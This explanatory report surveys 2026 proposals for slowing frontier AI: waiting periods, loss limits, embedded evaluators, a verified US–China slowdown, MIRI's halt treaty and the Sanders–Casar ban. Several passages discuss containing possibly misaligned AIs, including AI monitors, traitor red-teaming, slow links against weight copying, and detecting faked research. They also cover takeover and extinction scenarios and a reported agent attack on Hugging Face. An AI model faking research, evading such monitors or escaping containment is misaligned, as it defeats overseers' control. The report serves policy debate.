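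One was a waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and a small first step. He suggested that the law start with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. He chose a waiting period because companies have long used AI for routine parts of AI research, such as filtering data, and the line between routine help and dangerous self-improvement is hard to draw exactly.

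The mathematician Olle Häggström was nearly speechless at Dario Amodei's offer to wait 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumed that people would lose control of AI after six more generations of Claude, in which case waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, but now thought 85 was more accurate.

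Even 84 days may be an overestimate. Gould and Bostock found that, in an AI Futures Project model of AI progress, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by only 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026).

| Length of each wait | Six waits added together | Delay in Gould and Bostock's model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 37 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 126 days |

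The delays are short because the company continues its research during the wait with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose a new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one did. A wait of *W* days then delays progress by *W*(1 − 1/*s*) days. A 60-day wait delays progress by 10 days if the new model speeds up research by 20 percent, and by 30 days if it doubles the speed.

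The wait therefore does little while AI improves gradually and more when it improves in leaps. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. A 60-day wait would also let models help build their successors only about six times a year, however fast the models became, compared with about 26 times for a 14-day wait. This protection against a runaway process may be more valuable than the average delay suggests. But the protection depends on what counts as a new model. The legal version would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

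Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, when the model learns from a vast amount of text. The company decided that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment than it could yet provide, so it postponed the start by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

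Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would give up about half its lead by waiting that long. The delay is better evidence of willingness to slow down than any of the year's statements, although only Anthropic knows when the training would otherwise have begun.

Companies that want to slow down together also need a shared measure of their progress. In November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually came next, its loss is −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*. A model that always gave the right word a one-in-ten chance would have a loss of about 2.3, and better models have lower losses. Each company would promise not to train a model below a certain loss until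 it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic's chief science officer answered with his own company's figures on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but says a limit based on it would need to be combined with other measures. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so a company could stop at the agreed loss and keep making its model much more capable. Pachocki's scheme looks safer under antitrust law than a joint agreement because each company would adopt the limit individually, but matching public commitments are much like what the subscribers are suing over.

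### Who checks the companies

Amodei likens embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks the comparison fails. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. An evaluator invited by the company can report a broken promise but can't impose a fine or stop a training run. The company can also end the arrangement, which gives the evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with it.

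Karpf's broader objection is that companies can't be trusted to restrain themselves when so much money is at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's warning about commercial pressure but notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei gave it. Anthropic went ahead with its public share sale in November. OpenAI postponed its own, and Altman said it would wait until the company could make confident decisions about safety. Amodei's November proposals partly meet Karpf's objection, because they would make embedded evaluators a legal requirement. They would do more if the government chose or licensed the evaluators, which the leaked bill would not have required.

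Evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk to them. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

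Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's statements to staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company does have secrets that its staff should not share, even with a trusted evaluator, and a researcher might break a reasonable rule with good intentions. But less than a month earlier, Altman had promised outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. If staff can lose their jobs over how they talk to an evaluator, most will say as little as possible. Any serious scheme would need written rules on what employees may disclose, and protection for those who follow them.

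### What one company can do alone

In June, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would mainly change which company led. Suppose a company is *L* months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for *P* months, while the rival carries on as before. The pause delays the frontier by *L* or *P* months, whichever is smaller. A company with a three-month lead that stopped for a year would delay the frontier by three months and end up nine months behind. Anthropic's six-week delay could hold back the frontier by the full six weeks only if its lead was at least that long.

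The calculation assumes that the rival does not react. Amodei thinks companies influence one another a lot, and he calls the effect he wants a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that a leading company can do more to improve the practices of others, which is his reason for staying near the front even though this speeds up the whole field.

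Events in 2026 give Amodei some support. OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators within days of Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI was then first to publish its pretraining losses, and Anthropic followed. These practices require fairly little sacrifice, however, and it is much less clear that a company would copy one that delayed its progress by months. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, which is not worth it if even the safest company is not safe enough. Amodei also concedes that a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully, which weakens the case for staying in the lead.

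Critics such as Häggström want a company to stop unilaterally and say publicly why, a proposal known as SURA (Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness). Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. The writer Scott Alexander has argued against the idea, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, have defended it. Like Amodei, SURA's supporters are counting on a company's ability to influence others. If a leading company gave up billions of dollars because it thought its product might kill everyone, governments might take the danger more seriously than if they read another essay about it. If they did not, the company would have lost its lead and its influence over what happened next.

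Competition from Chinese companies limits how long American companies could slow down, even if they all agreed to. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but he also says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Using up that whole lead would gain less than two years, and probably less than one. Tighter export controls might lengthen the lead, which is partly why Amodei supports them. Chinese progress might also slow down if it depends on copying American models.

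Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks much more time is needed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with Beijing.

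## The case for a verified US–China slowdown

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, proposes such a slowdown. Under the plan, the United States and China agree to limit how fast AI improves, and each can check that the other is complying. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen led the work. His co-authors were Lifland, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project. Greenblatt's own plans A to E are a separate scheme.

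### A recommendation written as a story

The team's earlier scenario, AI 2027, was a forecast in which each step was what they thought most likely to happen next. Companies automated AI research in 2027, and one version ended with human extinction and the other with a few people holding power permanently. Plan A is a recommendation. It assumes that the US government makes good decisions and tries to work out realistically how everyone else would respond. Scott Alexander, who wrote part of Plan A, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that other countries still try to thwart America when they have reason to.

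In an August interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo said that many plans fail once somebody works through them in detail. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese officers rehearsed their attack in a war game, and the player commanding the American fleet ambushed them from the north. They dismissed the result because the Americans weren't supposed to know they were coming, then lost the real battle in much the same way. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks Plan A avoids the hardest test of this kind because it assumes the political change it needs.

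In the story, Congress passes a modest AI transparency law in 2027. By 2028 AI dominates the presidential election, and the winner takes office with five options.

| Plan | What the United States does | Time gained for safety |
|---|---|---|
| D: race | Develops AI as fast as it can | None |
| C: burn the lead | Slows down, but stays ahead of China | A few months |
| B: fight China | Slows down, and holds China back with export controls, cyberattacks or even military strikes | Somewhat more than under C |
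| A: verified slowdown | Makes a deal with China to develop AI cautiously | About ten years |
| S: shut it all down | Agrees with China to stop | The most, if the deal lasts |

The paper treats Plan S, a complete shutdown, as a serious option but predicts that it would eventually break down. In its scenario, the US president chooses Plan A after several scares like the one over Anthropic's Mythos. China accepts because it has similar fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

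Kokotajlo now regrets that so little happens in the story before this deal. He thinks stricter rules at home would be easier to pass and would make China more likely to agree. The dates are a bigger problem. In August he gave even odds that superintelligence would arrive by about 2028, but the president who is supposed to prevent it wouldn't take office until January 2029. Even Larsen's estimate of 2030, which the story uses, would leave only about a year to negotiate.

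### What companies could still do

The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and track down existing ones (98.5 percent of them, by the proposal's estimate). The chips would go into data centres that both sides could inspect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others would stay private and keep training and selling models, but only up to a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise by the same amount at the same time. The two governments would also ban the most dangerous research methods.

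There would be two kinds of data centre. Those that serve customers would have slow connections between their chips, which makes training a large model very inefficient. Users' conversations would stay as private as they are now. The other data centres would be used for research and training. They would have inspectors from several countries, and their operators would publish nearly everything they did.

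Under the proposed slowdown, most progress would come from larger training runs, with few new algorithms, because if the deal fails, governments can destroy chips but can't make people forget an algorithm. Larger models can also reason in readable text, whereas a smaller model might need to reason in "neuralese", a stream of numbers that people can't read, to be as capable.

Suppose that in 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job, and researchers around the world immediately start arguing about whether to allow it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan has no procedure for settling such an argument, short of the two sides destroying each other's data centres. One of the authors replied that countries would have to handle each case as it came, and that this would still be much better than the present situation. That may be true,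 but the agreement would mainly have to deal with disagreements over what is too dangerous, and without a way to settle them it is likely to be fragile.

### Publishing the research

The authors call their disclosure rule "total research transparency". Roughly, the public could see whatever a company's own researchers can see, including training code and model designs, and anyone could run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would stay secret, even from the researchers.

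Ajeya Cotra argues for this rule from experience in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*. Cotra works at METR and had just led its study of whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta might lose control of their models. METR had to write its questions in advance and show that each was clearly relevant to the risk. It could ask whether a model reasoned in neuralese, but not for a detailed description of how the company trained it. Lawyers and press officers checked the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss them. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

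With total transparency, outsiders could look for problems that nobody had thought to ask about. Experts at rival companies, who have the most relevant knowledge and a good reason to complain, could point out violations as they happened. Cotra admits that total transparency would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and a large part of America's lead over China. She expects to have to settle for outside auditors with more limited access.

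The main objection to Plan A is that it would spread dangerous knowledge. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement expects researchers to discover an algorithm that could run superhuman AI on modest hardware. Control of large data centres would then matter little, and under Plan A the whole world would have the algorithm. The AI Futures Project answers that companies will do less research if they have to give away the results, and that regulators would steer them away from the most dangerous work. Another participant in the discussion added that if only the US and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could still use it in secret.

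Dean has since accepted that slowing research would depend mainly on regulators, and that publication alone would not be enough. A sceptical reader imagined a case in which an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the method also makes the AI smarter, and write to the American regulator, which has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined out of concern that an ocean data centre was harming fish. By the time the regulator reaches its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. The reader doubted that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than half.

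This is a serious problem for the plan, because a published method can't be withdrawn if the regulators turn out to be too slow. The authors say they could accept less disclosure, but that would leave outsiders closer to the position Cotra describes.

### Who would gain power

Publishing algorithms would also help other companies and countries catch up. Before the deal, the United States has 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 8 percent and everyone else 12 percent. By 2040, the United States has 35 percent, China 20 percent and everyone else 45 percent. Other countries would have little say over the rules, but would get data centres, access to the models and part of the wealth. Kokotajlo thinks several AI companies are not enough if they are all in one country, since its government could seize them all. Openness would also help courts and legislatures see what a president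 was doing with AI, and make it harder for a company to give its models secret loyalties.

Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks the plan would make governments far too powerful. He argues that states have usually done more harm with concentrated power than companies have, and that equipment for monitoring data centres and shutting down training would be easy to abuse. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that an American president can already commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act or block its models with export controls, and that publication would let everybody else see what the government can already see.

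The June order against Anthropic supports the authors' argument about existing powers. But as one reader of their response noted, a president who uses those powers today suffers politically and may lose in court. Plan A would make close supervision routine. One of the authors conceded that this is a real disadvantage for anyone who expects governments to use the extra involvement badly. Openness would also protect people much less in China. Chinese citizens might be able to read how a company trained a model, but they couldn't vote out a government that used the model to watch them.

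### What has to happen before 2040

In the story, the ceiling rises quickly in the early 2030s and stops rising in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. The story sets the limit at this level because weaker systems would teach researchers less, and stronger ones might be impossible to contain.

At first, safety would depend on containment, because nobody could be sure that the AIs shared human goals. Connections to the outside would be so slow that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to human monitors. Teams would keep trying to break the defences, sometimes with AIs playing traitors.

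Researchers would use these systems to work on alignment, starting with how to tell whether an AI was doing honest research or faking it. Once they were very confident that the AIs were aligned, governments would give the AIs the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. The authors guess this confidence might come around 2040. Politicians would still make ordinary policy, but an AI could refuse to launch missiles for somebody attempting a coup.

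Building superintelligence requires stronger evidence, because a method that works for expert-level AI may fail for something much smarter. In the story, superintelligence arrives soon after the handover, but Alexander says that is mainly to keep the plot moving. If the AIs thought they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that long.

The authors don't want to wait that long before the handover, because agreements between rivals tend to collapse. The New START nuclear treaty ended in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted only a few years. Better chips would make secret projects easier, and a country might already be running one. The authors estimate that a project using the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors missed would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. They propose a decade of work under the deal, but according to Friedman, they see a 48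 percent chance that the deal would collapse or be badly weakened within that time.

### A slowdown with an economic boom

Life would still change extremely fast. The economy would roughly double every year, and only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo. At today's growth of 3 or 4 percent a year, doubling takes about 20 years. In this scenario, the average person becomes about 200 times richer during the 2030s, which implies growth of about 70 percent a year.

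The reasoning is that AI and robots could do nearly every job, and factories could make more of them much faster than human populations grow. If robots built the factories that made more robots, the workforce might double every year. The government would share the proceeds through a "citizen's dividend" linked to the amount of computing power. The dividend would start at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reach $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices.

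Kokotajlo expects governments to restrain growth, partly because small differences in growth rates would soon upset the balance of power. If America grew by 150 percent a year and China by 100 percent, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years ((2.5/2)^10). The plan would therefore confine AI-driven industry to special zones that all sides could monitor.

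Krier thinks Plan A moves much too quickly from AI that can do a task to robots that are reliable, legal and fully part of a business. A reader who had worked in industry similarly said that even folding sheet metal is extremely hard for a machine to learn. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, replies that slower growth would hardly change the case for the plan. It would make the plan harder to win support for, though, because the dividend is supposed to compensate people for losing their jobs.

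### If the deal broke down

Tom Davidson of Forethought raises the most worrying technical objection in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The plan holds back software while the world builds about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. If the deal then failed and the race resumed, the extra chips would make recursive self-improvement much faster. Davidson gives the plan's estimate as a fivefold speedup for each tenfold increase in computing power, while Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the figure was about three. For a process that would have taken a year in 2030, the two figures give the following times.

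| When the deal fails | Five times as fast per tenfold increase | Three times as fast per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

The shortest times are probably too short, because some experiments take a week no matter how many chips are available. But even 41 days would leave governments little time to respond.

The authors propose "mutually assured compute destruction" as a safeguard. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its new ones in Canada, where the other side could easily seize or destroy them. Each country would also have a switch to disable the other's new chips. If the deal collapsed, both would lose what they had built since it began, ideally without a war. The idea is close to MAIM, and the authors agreed to credit it after Hendrycks complained that they had not.

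Davidson doubts that governments would notice cheating and act on it within days, or that they would be willing to act at all. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres but would expect to lose its own in return. Both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, because otherwise the cheater could quickly rebuild. This would leave China with about a tenth of America's computing power, down from more than half. China might well decide not to strike, and an American president who expected that would be more tempted to cheat.

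Davidson's alternative is to stop building chips and let software improve slowly. This would remove much of the danger of a sudden race, but new algorithms could leak to secret projects, and the resulting models might be harder to understand. Davidson tentatively prefers this version, but still thinks the original plan would reduce the risk of AI takeover by much more than it would increase the risk of Chinese domination.

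### Would either government sign?

Friedman argues that whatever attracts one government would put off the other. China would gain American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington wants to prevent. A deal that protected America's lead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspections can show whether a country is complying with a deal, but they can't make it want one. Friedman would start with narrower steps, such as crisis hotlines and shared tests for specific dangers.

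A reader of the announcement added that what is good for China may not be good for Xi and his circle, who could lose power over a much richer population. The authors reply that Chinese leaders would be in far more danger if America built superintelligence first. Friedman answers that the leaders might fully understand this danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control.

The American government would probably be harder to persuade than the Chinese, since it would give up more. It would have to believe that its lead was not worth keeping, because whoever won the race would lose control of the AI. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped improve the plan, thinks the authors undermine this message by talking so much about a race with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right, but that the authors had wanted to use terms that policymakers already used.

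When they published the plan, the authors gave it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. By early August, Kokotajlo had raised his own estimate from 15 to 18 percent and lowered his estimate for an all-out race from 30 to 20 percent, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The *Pacing the Frontier* statement had also encouraged him. He gave these figures before Trump and Xi rebuffed a slowdown in September.

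Nate Soares of MIRI calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts that it would work as written. He expects that people and AIs working together on alignment would settle on the wrong answers. He thinks trying it might still be worthwhile, because it could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down AI development altogether.

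## The case for halting superintelligence

Soares would rather governments halted work on superintelligence now. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth. They say it wouldn't matter whether an American or Chinese company or government built it, because none of them would know how to control it.

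The argument starts from the fact that developers train AI models instead of programming their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions or trillions of weights until the model performs well, but nobody can read the weights well enough to tell what goals it has, or edit them to give it a chosen goal. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. A superintelligence might satisfy its goals in equally unexpected ways, with no need for people. It could kill them to stop them from building a competitor, or by using up what they need to live.

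Engineers usually learn from their failures, but the first serious failure with superintelligence could leave no chance to try again. Researchers can practise only on systems too weak to take over, and their methods must then work the first time on a system that could. Yudkowsky and Soares liken this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair after launch.

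Scher, Abecassis and colleagues start from a weaker premise in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also from MIRI. Many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent, and the paper argues that this is already far too high. Regulators demand strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Someone who is nearly certain of extinction will accept almost any sacrifice to prevent it, but someone who puts the chance at 10 percent has to ask how long a halt would last and what people would give up.

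Scher and colleagues also distrust Plan A's reliance on AI to do the alignment research. Early AGI might be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and a stronger system would be more dangerous to rely on. Researchers would need a system that was already trustworthy, or a way to get honest work out of an untrustworthy one. Scher and colleagues concede that this might succeed if companies became much more cautious, but they call it an irresponsible gamble.

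Some of the people building AI say they would stop if everyone else did. Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. Those who favour a halt conclude that governments must require all AI developers to stop at the same time.

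### The draft agreement

Under the MIRI proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. Scher and colleagues estimated that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would therefore try to bring in every other country by offering security and access to AI for permitted uses, and it would sanction those that refused.

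The agreement would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. Its limits are much lower than those in other proposals.

| Rule | Operations in one training run | What happens above that number |
|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement, lower limit | 10^22 | The coalition must approve and monitor the run |
| Draft agreement, upper limit | 10^24 | Nobody may do the run |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10^25 | Development pauses until a new department has set rules |
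| Biden's 2023 order | 10^26 | The company had to report to the government |
| Intelsat for AGI | 10^27 | Complying countries outside the project may not do the run |

The proposed agreement would forbid anyone to train another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which was released in January 2025 and took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

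Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are leading Nvidia chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one. Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and inspect the facilities for forbidden training.

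The agreement would also ban some research, though Scher and colleagues say that banning research is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that, each year, better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third of what it was. At that rate, a training run that takes 10^26 operations today would take fewer than 2 × 10^21 in ten years, which is below even the agreement's lower limit. If this continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. A single discovery can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brought about two years' worth.

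Plan A would publish nearly all such research, while the MIRI agreement would try to prevent the research itself. Only thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, so governments could interview them. Governments could also protect whistleblowers and check approved training runs for unfamiliar methods. Work on specific applications, such as self-driving cars, could continue.

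Tracking researchers and chips would give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that without a halt, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, a much greater concentration of power. The comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, people would live under surveillance for a long time to avoid a distant danger.

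Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, countries could disrupt a project by other means, so the halt would ultimately depend on threats like those in MAIM. But the line for intervening would be much earlier and clearer than MAIM's, since a forbidden training run is easier to define than a bid for dominance.

The halt might last decades. Before lifting it, governments might require years of success in alignment research, broad agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They might also allow only a single project, monitored by the whole world, to build superintelligence. The United States and China would presumably both have to agree that these conditions had been met, so either could prolong the halt.

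Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist, and propose starting with smaller steps to build confidence. But they say governments must halt development before anyone trains a model that can do much of AI research. After that, inspectors would have to control how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones. That point may already be close. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its research.

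### From a public statement to a bill in Congress

In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, but the companies did not pause. The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, went further, calling for a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) cites both men in support of a separate bill. The statement's wording is broad enough to unite people who would disagree about how low to set a training limit or who should judge whether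 scientists have reached a consensus.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, turned the demand into a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's Senate office, they point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their ability to make it safe.

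The bill's definition of superintelligence changed before it was introduced. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the planned bill, proposed banning systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which would cover AGI. The introduced version covers systems that beat people at most tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Both versions also cover any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

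The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. Work on models trained with 10^25 or more operations would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build advanced AI, and would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved.

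The bill would also ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. One is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Others include getting around restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people, and modifying its own functions. Nobody could develop, own, fund or use such a system, even inside a company.

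*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One was Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be playing such games. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

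In November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republicans. It would leave most AI alone and target the process that could make a later halt impossible. But someone would have to define recursive self-improvement, and the September bill uses the term only once, without defining it. Amodei's waiting period does not require a definition of the term, but it allows self-improvement to continue between waits.

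### Would it ban today's AI?

Reason argues that Sanders and Casar's bill would make systems the leading AI companies already own illegal. When they introduced the bill, Sanders and Casar said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and the bill lists both abilities as precursors to superintelligence. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations, so an engineer who misjudged what a model could do might be at risk of prosecution.

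Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI. People who fear superintelligence might add that a ban that covered only harmless systems would be useless, and that a model able to automate AI research is what they want to stop. That argument supports a strict rule better than a vague one. Almost any chatbot can deceive somebody, so a prosecutor could use a vague rule about deception against ordinary products.

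The MIRI agreement limits computing power and research methods, which inspectors can measure more easily than a capacity for deception. But it would also stop companies from training a harmless general-purpose model if the training run exceeded the computing limit.

### What people would give up

The technology think tank ITIF (2026) called a ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Advocates of a halt reply that people could keep using existing models and specialised systems could keep improving. Casar, too, hopes for medical breakthroughs from AI. But general-purpose models, which medical researchers also use, would stop getting much better.

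Whether a halt is justified depends heavily on the risk of extinction, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would end all death as soon as it arrived. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. Among people alive today, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A 20-year halt would have to lower it by about 15 points. Someone who put the risk at 10 percent could not justify so long a halt on these terms, but Yudkowsky and Soares, who put it far higher, could justify a much longer one. A halt is easier to defend if superintelligence would save fewer lives, or if future generations also count.

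Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten that during a long delay the world would also still be at risk of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters that AI might help prevent. He thinks this is a reason to limit any delay to decades at most.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, would accept a pause even if it lasted for years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) objects to a ban that is permanent and applies only to the United States. The MIRI agreement meets both objections because it would cover the world and has conditions for ending. The Sanders-Casar bill meets them only partly, by directing the government to seek agreements with other countries. Congress could repeal the ban if scientists solved alignment, but the bill does not define what would count as solving it.

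### If the halt collapsed

Plan S, the shutdown that AI 2040 considers alongside Plan A, would have the United States and China stop for as long as the deal lasted. Some of its supporters hope for 25 years or more, and some would spend part of that time looking for ways to make people more intelligent so that they could do better alignment research. The usual objection is that the deal would eventually fail and the race would restart, perhaps faster than before because chips would have improved in the meantime. If algorithms had improved too, a university's computers might be able to train a dangerous model, and no one enforcing a treaty could then keep track of everyone who had the means.

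The MIRI agreement would restrict research to slow algorithmic progress, but would leave the chips in place. Scher and colleagues recognise that a country that broke the agreement could therefore resume development quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, leaving others plenty of time to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version because it seemed easier to agree on and would let people keep using existing AI.

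A reader of Plan A's announcement suggested adding the same dismantling to Plan S. One of the plan's authors thought the result might be as good as Plan A or better. It would certainly leave fewer chips available for a sudden race than Plan A, which would keep adding them. But it would be far harder to win support for, since it could disrupt the supply of chips for ordinary computers.

A halt that failed after ten years would still give alignment researchers ten more years. How much they could learn is uncertain, because they would be studying models no stronger than those available when the halt began. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports Plan A, says that going slower would be better if it were possible, so he disagrees with Plan S mostly about what governments can achieve.

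### The advantage to a cheat

A country that cheats gains more when everyone else has stopped. The same Plan A author gave the example of a secret project with 100,000 chips. Under Plan A, it would be competing with a world full of expert-level AI, so its advantage would be small. Under Plan S, the rest of the world would have stopped, and by 2040 the project might be only a few years from automating AI research.

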